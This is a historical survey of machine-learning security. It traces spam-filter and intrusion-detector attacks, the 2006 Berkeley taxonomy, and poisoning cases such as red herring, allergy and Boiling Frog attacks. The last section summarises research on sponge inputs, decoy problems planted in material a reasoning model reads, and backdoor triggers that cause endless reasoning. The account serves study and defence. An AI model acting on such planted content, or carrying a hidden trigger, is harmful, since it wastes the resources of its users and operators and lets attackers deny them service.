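# Early frameworks for the security of machine learning, 2004 to 2012

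## Learned filters and detectors, and the attacks they faced by 2006

Research on the security of machine learning studies how systems that learn from data behave when an attacker who wants them to fail can supply some of that data. The field grew out of efforts to block junk e-mail and detect break-ins on computers and networks. In both areas, programmers had begun to replace hand-written rules with programs that derive their own rules from examples, and some of the people sending the data stood to gain from the programs' mistakes. Between 2004 and 2012, a small number of researchers developed general schemes for describing attacks on these programs. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known scheme in 2006.

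*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), dates the first work to 2004, on spam filters. Many later papers place the start in 2014, when researchers were finding that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

### How a filter learns from examples

The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), described a filter simple enough to follow by hand. Graham kept two piles of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, with about 4,000 messages in each. These piles are the filter's training data, and the pile a message belongs to is its label. The program cuts every message into words and word-like fragments, including pieces of the header and the HTML code, and counts how often each one occurs in either pile. From the counts it gives each word a score, which estimates the probability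 that a message containing the word is spam:

score = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b and g are the word's counts in spam and legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in each category. Graham doubled g to bias the scores toward legitimate mail. With 4,000 messages in each category, a word that occurs 40 times in spam and 5 times in legitimate mail scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. He also kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored very rare words, and gave words the filter had never seen a score of 0.4.

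When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from the neutral 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

If the result exceeds 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Two words scoring 0.97 and 0.99 are enough to give 0.9997. Innocent words lower the result just as strongly. Graham printed one spam that had slipped through because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", words from his own correspondence about programming that each scored 0.01. A spammer who knew the right words could deliberately get messages through the same way.

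A classifier is a learned rule that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. A false negative is a harmful input that it classes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless input that it classes as harmful. Graham reported fewer than 5 missed spams per 1,000 and no false positives, though only on his own mail. He biased the scores against false positives because he thought that, for most users, losing a legitimate message was about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

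Graham's filter gets its rule by counting. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the more general form, in which the learner searches a family of possible rules F for the one that fits the labeled examples best:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The formula applies to intrusion detectors as well as e-mail filters, with network events as the examples and "normal" and "intrusion" as the labels. Intrusion detectors had traditionally relied on rules written by experts, and learning was attractive mainly because those rules often missed new kinds of break-in.

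Some detectors learn from normal behavior alone. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an influential design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. During a period without attacks, the detector records every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards it counts the runs that are not in its records, and a high count suggests that an intruder has taken over the program.

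Mail and software change quickly, so most of these systems learn more than once. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deletion would add a labeled example to the matching training set. Retraining means learning again from the enlarged sets. In online learning, there is no separate training phase, and the classifier keeps adjusting as data comes in.

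### The stationarity assumption

A learning algorithm minimizes a filter's errors on past mail because future mail is not available for training. It is reasonable to expect the filter to work on future mail under stationarity, the assumption that the data it will classify come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, if one message in fifty contained the word "mortgage" during training, and most of those were spam, the same should hold next month.

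Stationarity often fails for harmless reasons, such as people changing jobs or taking up new subjects. Researchers call this concept drift and had methods for it before 2004. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained that these methods are not enough for spam because they allow the source of the data to change over time but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Spammers change their mail because of the filter. Once the filter has learned that "mortgage" signals spam, they have a reason to stop using the word, and that reason is stronger the better the filter was at using it to detect spam.

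Filter developers expected retraining to keep up with spammers' tricks, and for a while it did. A year after his first essay, Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reviewed the tricks spammers had begun to use against learned filters. Misspellings backfired. "Viagra" scored 0.9848 in his filter and "V1agra" scored 0.9998, because legitimate senders don't write "V1agra". Random dictionary words had little effect, because most of them had never appeared in the spam or legitimate mail used to train the filter and so counted as neutral. His filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. But by his own account he had been seeing this kind of spam for only a couple of months, so the figure is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined opponent.

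Learned filters then spread quickly. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, called them the standard in January 2004 and found that most of them stopped improving at about 99.9% accuracy. Zdziarski (2008), another filter author, recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that most people in the field had trusted statistical filters to fight spam for them. He complained that machine learning had become caught in the same cat-and-mouse game it was supposed to end.

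Retraining gives an attacker a second way to break stationarity, because anyone can send mail to a filter's owner and some of that mail becomes training data. Barreno and colleagues point out that an online learner changes its rule by definition, so an adversary can try to influence how it changes, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

### Why security engineers start from a threat model

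A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Engineers write one first because "secure" means little without it. A filter may hold up well against a spammer who guesses at innocent words but fail against one who has seen its table of scores. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples of attackers with different goals. A virus writer wants the detector to miss the virus, which is a false negative. A dishonest merchant may want the detector to block customers on their way to a competitor's web store, which requires false positives. A defense designed only against the virus writer could make the merchant's attack easier.

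Wagner and Soto observed that inventors of new intrusion detectors often tested them against the attacks popular at the time. Attackers adapt, so a detector that does well on such a test may lose its value as soon as many sites install it. Wagner and Soto therefore assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, reasoning that the code of any popular product will leak.

In 2002, Graham had similarly asked how well spammers could get past the filter "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing." His answer amounts to an informal threat model. The spammer wants to make a sale and can write anything that includes some kind of sales pitch. He may know the filter's method but not its scores, which differ from user to user. The model describes an ordinary spammer well, but it leaves out attackers who would tamper with the two piles of mail used to train the filter, and those who would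 want it to throw away good mail.

### Separate lines of work, 1993 to 2005

The oldest theory of learning from data corrupted by an adversary came from computer scientists concerned mostly with unreliable equipment. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li used Leslie Valiant's model, in which a learner receives random examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right. Like Valiant, they gave each example a fixed chance of being bad. An adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, can replace each bad example with anything. Kearns and Li mentioned faulty teachers, bad transmission lines and hardware errors as reasons for studying this. Because such faults follow no convenient pattern, they assumed the worst one possible and proved limits on the share of bad examples a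 learner can withstand. The finished rule is tested on clean data from the original distribution, so stationarity fails only for the training data.

Theorists still use the model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) starts from it. The model was of little use to someone running a spam filter in 2002, who did not know what fraction of incoming mail was hostile and whose problems came mainly from messages sent after training.

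Work on intrusion detectors dealt with attacks made after training. Wagner and Soto used the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised so that the detector classifies it as the program's normal behavior, and they demonstrated one against a working detector. The attacker looks for harmful behavior that already fits the training records, without altering them.

John Graham-Cumming, the author of the mail filter POPFile, applied the idea to spam in a talk at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He sent himself 10,000 copies of the same message, each with a fixed number of random words added, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which few of the added words had helped. Graham had found that random words are mostly useless.

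The method found odd words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a Python mailing list, one contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. The method's weakness was that these words would not help mail get past anybody else's filter. A spammer would have to repeat the process for each recipient, and would need some way of learning which copies had arrived. Graham-Cumming could simply check, because the inbox was his own.

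Later the same year, Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington modeled the contest between filter and spammer as a formal game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier earns points for correct decisions and loses them for errors. Adversary earns points for each spam that gets through and loses points for each change made to a message. Against a word-scoring filter of the naive Bayes type, a close relative of Graham's, Adversary's best move is to find the changes that bring the message below the filter's threshold for the fewest points lost, and to make them only if the delivered spam would earn more points than that. Classifier can work out this strategy too, and use it to estimate how likely it is that an incoming message began as a more obvious spam and that Adversary altered it into its present form.

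They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The figures below are for the setting in which Classifier's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam.

| What Adversary may do | Spams missed by the plain filter | Spams missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
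| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the plain filter. The recovery in the last column is impressive, but it depends on generous assumptions: each player knows the other's costs exactly, Adversary does not suspect that Classifier is prepared, and nobody has tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that players are unlikely to have such full knowledge in practice.

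They also ran the game for many rounds, with Adversary adding words to spam and both sides relearning each round. When blocking legitimate mail carried the heaviest penalty, neither side settled on a stable strategy, and retraining kept the filter competitive but never let it win. The filter soon learned to treat the legitimate-looking words that Adversary added as signs of spam, so Adversary stopped using them. The filter then learned to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail again, and Adversary went back to using them.

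In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier. They asked how an attacker who starts with less knowledge could learn enough to defeat the classifier, and gave efficient methods for linear classifiers, a common family.

By the end of 2005, there was a fair amount of work on attacks against learned filters and detectors, but little connection between its parts. Kearns and Li let the adversary corrupt the training data, while Dalvi and colleagues assumed that this could not happen. Wagner and Soto, Graham-Cumming, Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek all considered attackers who wanted to evade detection. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, Adversary gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message, so the dishonest merchant would have no reason to play.

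Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar, all at Berkeley, presented *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at a computer security symposium in Taipei in March 2006. They asked the familiar question of whether an adversary can get a particular attack past a learning system, and also whether an adversary could make the system so unreliable that its administrators switch it off. They proposed a single scheme to cover both questions, which classifies attacks by whether they influence training, which security property they violate and how narrowly they are targeted.

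In *Machine Learning for Computer Security*, their December 2006 introduction to a set of journal papers, Chan and Lippmann listed several ways to subvert a classifier and wrote that it remained to be seen whether any systematic approach could make classifiers more robust. In 2010 the Berkeley researchers Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar still maintained that earlier research had not offered "a comprehensive view of attacks". Their article that year restated the scheme as a formal game and used it to sort the existing literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2011 paper by Joseph, Nelson and Tygar with Ling Huang and Benjamin Rubinstein, revised the scheme again and added attacks on privacy.

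## The 2006 taxonomy and its first axis: attacks on training and attacks on the trained model

The Berkeley scheme classifies every attack on three axes. Influence describes whether the attacker affects what the system learns. Security violation describes the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets harmful inputs through, and an availability violation makes the system unusable, mainly by causing false positives. Specificity describes how narrowly the attacker aims. Each axis has two positions, so there are eight kinds of attack.

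In 2006 Barreno and colleagues illustrated these with an intrusion detector and put two of the eight in a single cell. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues filled all eight with attacks on a spam filter, shortened here:

| Influence | Specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
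| Causative | Indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several versions of a spam | Train the filter to block much of the owner's legitimate mail |
| Exploratory | Targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies flood that inbox |
| Exploratory | Indiscriminate | Disguise many spams and see which get through | Do the same to any of several people, for example in one organization |

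### Causative and exploratory attacks

A causative attack changes what the model learns by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack probes or exploits the trained model without influencing training. Most researchers now call the main form of causative attack poisoning and the main form of exploratory attack evasion.

A spammer selling watches could try either kind of attack. In an exploratory attack, the spammer rewrites the sales pitch until it gets through the filter, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. This doesn't change the filter, but the new pitch may sell fewer watches. In a causative attack, the spammer keeps the pitch and gets the filter to learn that its words are harmless.

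Barreno (2008), in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, argued that causative attacks are "more fundamentally learning attacks". Many kinds of system, including those with hand-written rules, perform badly on cleverly altered inputs, but an attacker can mislead a system into forming a wrong model only if it learns from data. Barreno added that exploratory attacks still deserve study, because learned classifiers have regularities of their own that an attacker may be able to exploit. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that the known attacks on deployed spam filters were mostly attempts to disguise spam, which are exploratory attacks, but that they found causative attacks more interesting because these were potentially more harmful.

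### How the definition of an exploratory attack changed

The definition of a causative attack stayed much the same from 2006 to 2011, but the definition of an exploratory attack changed twice. In 2006, an exploratory attack used methods "such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information". In Barreno's thesis of May 2008 and the 2010 article, exploratory attacks instead "exploit misclassifications". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) returned to the discovery of information and specified that the information could be about the detector "or its training data".

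The wording affects what counts as an attack and when the attack is over. Under the 2006 wording, John Graham-Cumming's search for words that would get a message past his filter is an exploratory attack. Under the 2010 wording, the search is preparation, and the attack comes when a spam message containing the words gets through. A spammer who happens to add a word that works, without learning anything about the filter, fits the 2010 definition better than the 2006 one. Someone who works out a filter's rules but never sends any spam fits the 2006 definition better.

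The 2010 wording suits a spam filter better, since the owner is harmed when spam arrives, not when a spammer learns something. It doesn't work well for an attacker who wants the information itself. Huang and colleagues had good reason to return to the older wording because they had added privacy violations to the scheme, in which an attacker may extract confidential facts about the training data without causing any misclassification. For other attacks, the difference between the wordings is small. In both the 2010 and 2011 papers, an exploratory attacker can send new inputs to the classifier and possibly observe its decisions.

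### The two games

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues also wrote each kind of attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a set of training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E, which will determine the data that the classifier meets in use.
3. A training set X comes from a distribution P_T, over which the attacker has no influence. Training on X gives the classifier f = H(X).
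4. The attacker's procedure takes X and f, as far as the attacker knows them, and produces a new distribution, P_E = A_E(X, f). The evaluation data E come from P_E.
5. The classifier labels the data in E, and the players add up the cost:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), over all (x, y) in E

In the formula, x is an input such as a message, f(x) is the classifier's verdict and y is the true class. C gives the defender's cost for that verdict on that input. If a missed spam costs 1, a blocked legitimate message costs 10 and correct verdicts cost nothing, then 30 missed spams and 2 blocked legitimate messages cost 50 in total. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

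The causative game differs only in that the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T in step 2, which determines the training distribution P_T in step 3. The attacker's power depends on the setting. An attacker might completely control a small fraction of the training examples, or only slightly influence how the defender collects them.

Stationarity means P_T and P_E are the same distribution. An exploratory attacker breaks it by changing only P_E, while a causative attacker can change both.

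In the 2010 game, the defender first commits to a learning procedure, and the attacker may then respond to the resulting classifier. This order favors the attacker, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' game Classifier had the last move. Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker, as is common in security research.

Because A_E is a procedure and not a fixed batch of messages, it can include probing, or sending chosen inputs to the classifier and learning from its outputs. The game therefore includes the discovery of information as one of the attacker's methods, although the 2010 definition leaves it out. Such discovery affects the score only if it leads to errors on E.

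In 2011, Huang and colleagues merged the two games into one, in which an exploratory attacker does not use the procedure for corrupting training data. They noted that some causative attackers can influence only the training data. For instance, someone who wants a filter to block a victim's legitimate mail does not control what that mail says. The merged game still ends by comparing the classifier's predictions with the true classes, so an attacker who steals information without causing errors has no effect on the outcome, even though the 2011 definition covers such an attacker.

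### The watch seller

Barreno and colleagues illustrated causative attacks with an example they called trivial. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends the filter's owner the harmless advice "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?"

The two messages mean different things but contain the same nine words, with "you" occurring twice in the advice. A filter that only checks which words a message contains cannot tell them apart. If the advice is labeled as legitimate in the training data, the filter learns to associate the pitch's words with legitimate mail.

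Paul Graham's scoring formula shows roughly how large the effect could be. If "watch" occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate messages, its score is 0.8. Adding 45 copies of the advice to the legitimate messages would lower that score to 0.29. If the scores of all nine words fell by the same amount, the pitch's combined probability of being spam would fall from over 0.9999 to about 0.0003. In practice, some scores would fall less, because words like "you" and "it" already occur in thousands of messages and 45 more would hardly affect their scores.

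The filter also has to retrain on the advice before the campaign begins. Barreno and colleagues expected the attack to be harder for a pitch containing words like "Viagra", which are strong signs of spam.

Labels are probably the biggest practical obstacle. The advice really is harmless, so "legitimate" is a fair label for it. But an owner who receives 45 copies of the same odd message from a stranger may well mark them as spam. The attack would then backfire, because the filter would associate the words of the pitch more strongly with spam. Huang and colleagues thought it was hard to trick users into labeling spam as legitimate, and when they designed attacks on a real spam filter, they ruled out any that depended on this.

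### The red herring attack on Polygraph

A more realistic causative attack came from research on worms, programs that spread between computers by exploiting flaws in network software. Network filters often recognize a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm but rarely in harmless traffic. Polymorphic worms scramble their code differently in every copy, which makes a signature hard to find.

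In 2005 Newsome, Karp and Song presented Polygraph, a system that learns signatures for polymorphic worms. They had examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that nearly all of them force an attack to contain some fixed bytes, such as keywords that the web server expects or part of the memory address to which the attack diverts the server.

One of Polygraph's learning methods, the conjunction learner, collects every string of bytes that occurs in all the captured copies of a worm. Its signature matches any traffic that contains all of these strings. In a test with an attack on the Apache web server, three captured copies were enough to produce a signature that missed no other copies and wrongly matched 0.0024% of harmless traffic.

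The learner cannot identify which of the shared strings the worm needs. The Polygraph paper already mentioned that a worm's author could exploit this, and *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, worked out the attack in detail. The worm's author puts useless strings, called red herrings, into every early copy of the worm, and the learner includes them all in the signature. Later copies leave out one red herring, so the signature no longer matches them. Once the learner captures one of these copies, it removes that string from the signature, and the worm's author drops the next red herring. With 400 red herrings, the signature keeps failing until the learner has captured 400 copies.

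This version requires the worm to find out when a new signature is in use. A simpler version leaves the choice to chance: each copy contains each of α red herrings with probability p. After the learner has captured s copies, about αpˢ red herrings will have occurred in all of them, and these end up in the signature. A new copy matches only if it happens to contain every one of them. The expected share of copies that the signature misses is therefore

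F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, a signature learned from 100 copies still misses about 70% of new ones. The best p for the attacker is e^(−1/s), where s is the number of copies the learner has captured, so the attacker has to guess s in advance. Newsome and colleagues tested this with a real attack on a small web server. The attack already needed 800 bytes of padding, which had room for 400 two-byte red herrings, and the measured error rates agreed with the formula.

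They then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a defense that monitored 1,000 internet addresses. The worm picked addresses at random, so while the signature was useless, it would infect roughly 1,000 new machines for every copy the defense captured, at least early in the outbreak. A polymorphic worm without red herrings infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before the learner had the five copies it was assumed to need. Dropping red herrings one at a time raised this to 330,000 machines, and the random version with p = 0.999 reached 305,000.

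The simulated defense recognized every captured copy correctly and distributed each new signature instantly. A real defense would be slower, so these figures may well understate the damage. The figures also depend heavily on the learner. Polygraph had another learner that adds up scores for the strings it finds, much as a spam filter does. Red herrings have little effect on it because a copy can match without containing every string. Hamsa, a competing system, missed only 5% of copies when Polygraph's conjunction learner missed 70%. Huang and colleagues credit Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, with more general lower bounds for learning worm signatures under red herring attacks.

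Every captured copy really is a worm, so all the labels are correct, as they were with the watch seller's advice. Newsome and colleagues called an adversary who supplies correctly labeled but misleading examples "delusive", and they showed that checking the labels does not protect against one. In the 2010 game, A_T adds the red herrings to the copies used for training and A_E leaves them out of later copies.

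Newsome and colleagues had their own classification, which divides what the Berkeley scheme treats as a single category. They distinguished between attackers who can shape the worm's content, those who can get other traffic into the pool of suspected worms, and those who can plant examples in the pool of harmless traffic. The red herring attack needs only control over the worm's content, which every worm author has.

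### When a system retrains on what it meets

A copy of the worm that reaches a monitored address is both an attempt to get past the current signature and training data for the next one. Spam sent to a filter that retrains on the mail it receives can likewise be both an exploratory attack on the current filter and a causative attack on its next version.

This is a problem for the definitions, because the 2010 article requires that exploratory attacks "do not affect training", and very little of the spam sent to a regularly retrained filter would meet that requirement. Even the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, who only wanted to disguise their mail, changed what the filter learned.

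The distinction holds as long as each attack is classified relative to the model it targets. An input is exploratory for the model that classifies it and causative for any later model that learns from it. This fits Barreno and colleagues' explanation of the influence axis as a description of what the attacker can do. Anyone who can send mail to a filter that retrains on incoming messages has some causative power, whether or not they use it deliberately.

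Some attacks depend on inputs that both evade the trained model and corrupt its later training. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analyzed a simple detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. It retrains only on data it has accepted, so the attacker's points must get past the current detector to influence the next one. The attacker sends points that lie just inside the limit, in the direction of the intrusion they eventually want to carry out. Retraining on these points shifts the average toward them, and after enough rounds the intrusion itself falls within the limit.

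Huang and colleagues described a similar attack on a detector for a large computer network. Each week, the detector relearned the normal pattern of traffic from the previous week's data, excluding anything the old model had flagged as abnormal. To prepare for flooding one route through the network, the attacker added slightly more junk traffic to it each week. They called this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. When the junk traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed far more simulated floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Removing abnormal data did not stop the attack, because the model used to flag that data had itself been trained on the junk traffic.

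The 2010 article allows its formal games to repeat, with both players remembering earlier rounds and trying to minimize their total cost. But the rules have no step that moves one round's evaluation data into the next round's training set, and the attacks on both detectors depend on that step.

A learner that never retrains is still vulnerable. If Polygraph's conjunction learner had produced only one signature, the worm's author could have evaded it permanently by dropping a single red herring. Learning only from recent data is also risky. Newsome and colleagues assumed that the learner keeps all its old samples, because otherwise an attacker could prevent it from ever finding a correct signature. Keeping all the data makes a model much harder to shift, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that it also makes the model increasingly slow to follow legitimate changes. In 2011 they still regarded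 secure retraining as an open problem.

They also noticed that a filter can influence its own training through its users. People see the spam that reaches their inbox and correct the filter, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. If an attacker causes the filter to mark legitimate mail as spam, that mistake is therefore less likely to be corrected at the next retraining.

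## Integrity, availability and privacy: what an attack violates

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read protected information, integrity means they cannot tamper with it, and availability means legitimate users can reach it when they need it. The second axis of the Berkeley scheme, security violation, used two of these goals, integrity and availability, and linked each to a type of classification error.

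In 2010 Barreno and colleagues explained how a classifier's errors relate to security goals. A classifier that guards a system has an integrity goal, which is to stop attackers from reaching the system's assets, and an availability goal, which is to stop them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives violate the integrity goal, while false positives tend to violate the availability goal because the classifier itself turns harmless inputs away. "Integrity" has an unusual meaning here, since a spam message that reaches an inbox violates it even though nobody has tampered with anything.

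Whether a false positive violates integrity also depends on what counts as a positive. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), treats false positives in face recognition as an integrity problem, because a positive there is a match that lets someone in. In a spam filter, a positive is a message flagged as spam, so letting an attacker through is a false negative.

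### How the definition of availability changed

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". Their 2010 definition was denial of service, "usually via false positives". In 2011 Huang and colleagues used both versions, repeating the 2006 wording in their list of definitions but describing availability violations in the explanation below it as harmless inputs wrongly filtered out.

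An example shows when the difference matters. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spams. It normally blocks 1 of the legitimate messages and misses 20 of the spams. After an attack, its results look like this:

| | Delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | 999 | 1 |
| Spams | 600 | 400 |

Under the 2010 definition this is only an integrity attack, since the number of false positives hasn't changed. Under the 2006 definition it may also be an availability attack, because the filter now misses 60% of spam and its owner may well decide that it isn't worth running. The 2006 wording doesn't make clear whether an availability attack must cause many errors of each kind or only many errors in total.

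If the filter had instead blocked 600 legitimate messages and missed only the usual 20 spams, this would be an availability attack under every version. The versions differ again when the attack is very small. Suppose the dishonest merchant gets the filter to block a single order on its way to a competitor, so that false positives rise from 1 to 2. Under the 2010 version, that is a targeted availability attack. The 2006 table described targeted availability attacks as making the system unusable for one person or service, and losing one order hardly makes the filter unusable for the competitor.

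Some attacks let the defender choose which kind of error to make. In an inseparability attack, as Newsome and colleagues called it, a worm's author adds features of harmless traffic to the worm, so that the learner cannot find a classifier with both few false positives and few false negatives. Under the 2010 definition, this attack violates availability if a strict defender blocks harmless traffic, and integrity if a lenient one lets the worm through. The 2006 definition handles this case better.

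The type of error can also be a poor guide to the attacker's motive. A spammer, for example, may cause false positives in order to get spam delivered. Huang and colleagues pointed out that people whose filter blocks a lot of legitimate mail are likely to disable it, and will then see the spammer's advertisements.

### The allergy attack on Autograph

The red herring attack on Polygraph made a learner miss worms. The allergy attack makes a similar learner block legitimate traffic. Its target was Autograph, a system that Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, designed to produce worm signatures without human help. Autograph works in two stages:

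1. It selects suspicious traffic. Many worms of the time looked for victims by trying one address after another, so they made many failed connections. Once an outside machine has failed to connect to more than s addresses on the protected network, Autograph treats its successful connections as suspicious for the next 24 hours and stores their contents.
2. It looks for repeated content. When it has stored more than θ suspicious connections to the same service, such as a web server, it cuts their contents into blocks and counts how many connections contain each block. The most common blocks become signatures for network filters.

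Kim and Karp simulated a worm outbreak with 63 monitoring sites. With s = 2 and θ = 15, Autograph found the worm's signature before 2% of the vulnerable machines were infected, and it produced no signatures that matched harmless traffic.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, turned this process against the network it was meant to protect. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a particular resource, such as a web page. Autograph makes a signature from the content these requests share, and the filters then block everyone's requests for that resource.

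The settings that worked well in the simulation also make Autograph easy to trigger. It flags a machine as suspicious after failed connections to just three addresses, and sixteen suspicious connections to one service are enough to start the search for signatures. Chung and Mok considered the problem potentially more serious than the weakness of signatures against polymorphic worms. A harmful signature cuts off the network's users, while a useless one leaves the network about as exposed as before.

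Unlike the red herring attack, this one depends on wrong labels. The crafted requests are harmless, but Autograph's crude first stage marks them as suspicious. Kim and Karp had expected attackers to submit harmless traffic once such systems became known, and they hoped many sites could check proposed signatures for false positives. Their prototype let operators list signatures it should never use, though this helps only if the operator thinks of the right content beforehand. They proposed another check to detect scans from forged addresses, but an attacker who controls the scanning machine would pass it.

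### Are the axes independent?

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that each axis "operates independently". If so, an attacker should be able to violate availability without influencing training, but the paper gave little evidence for this.

The 2006 table gives no separate example of an indiscriminate exploratory availability attack. Its only entry for exploratory availability is finding a set of points that the learner misclassifies, which doesn't by itself make a system unusable. The 2010 example, an inbox flooded with replies to forged spam, is also weak, because those replies are not spam and a filter that delivers them has made no mistake.

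When Barreno and colleagues sorted the existing literature, they could fill these cells only with ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which have nothing to do with learning. They acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were "not common", and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service.

If availability violations mean false positives, an exploratory attacker has few ways to cause them. The attacker cannot change the classifier and usually cannot change what legitimate users send, so a harmless message will get the same verdict as before. To cause false positives, the attacker must impersonate other people or interfere with their inputs. In one of the 2010 paper's hypothetical cases, an attacker forges intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, and the defense blocks that machine. Papernot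 and colleagues later suggested that images which force a self-driving car to stop immediately could block a whole highway.

The axes are defined independently, but in practice an attacker's influence limits which violations are feasible. Even in 2016, Papernot and colleagues found that most attacks on availability relied on poisoning or lowering a model's confidence.

Another hypothetical case from 2010, which proved more important, involved spam filters that analyzed images. This took much longer than analyzing text, so an attacker could delay the mail by sending many images. Kim and Karp had similarly warned that an attacker might overload Autograph, because it has to reassemble the contents of every suspicious connection. Both attacks can work even if the system makes no classification errors.

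### Attacks that waste computation

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to neural networks. A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. The paper used a definition of availability from NIST, the US standards agency, that requires "timely and reliable access" to information, so a correct answer that arrives too late counts as a violation.

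Sponge examples work because many models need more computation for some inputs than for others. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces few zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it generates an end marker, so an input that leads to a longer output also takes more computation. A 50-character input slowed Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a 6,000-fold increase that *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites.

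Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are especially exposed to attacks that waste computation. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. The attack in *OverThink* (2025) plants decoy problems in outside material that a model reads while answering a user's question. The model works on the decoys but still gives the expected answer, so the user has little reason to notice. Reasoning tokens rose by as much as 46 times on one set of questions and 12 times on another. Filtering and paraphrasing the material helped little. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a single prompt kept the web version of DeepSeek-R1 working for more than ten minutes.

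These attacks do not interfere with training, so they belong in the exploratory availability cells, but they also have causative counterparts. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of the updates during training can raise a model's energy use and delay on every later input. An attacker could gain this control when a company outsources its training. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger activates) that locks a model into endless reasoning.

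Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain how this differs from ordinary denial of service. Attackers usually overwhelm a network with traffic, but here one normal-looking request can cause a disproportionate amount of work, so limits on the number or size of requests may fail to stop it. Some object detectors, for example, remove duplicates by comparing all the candidate boxes they have drawn around possible objects. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

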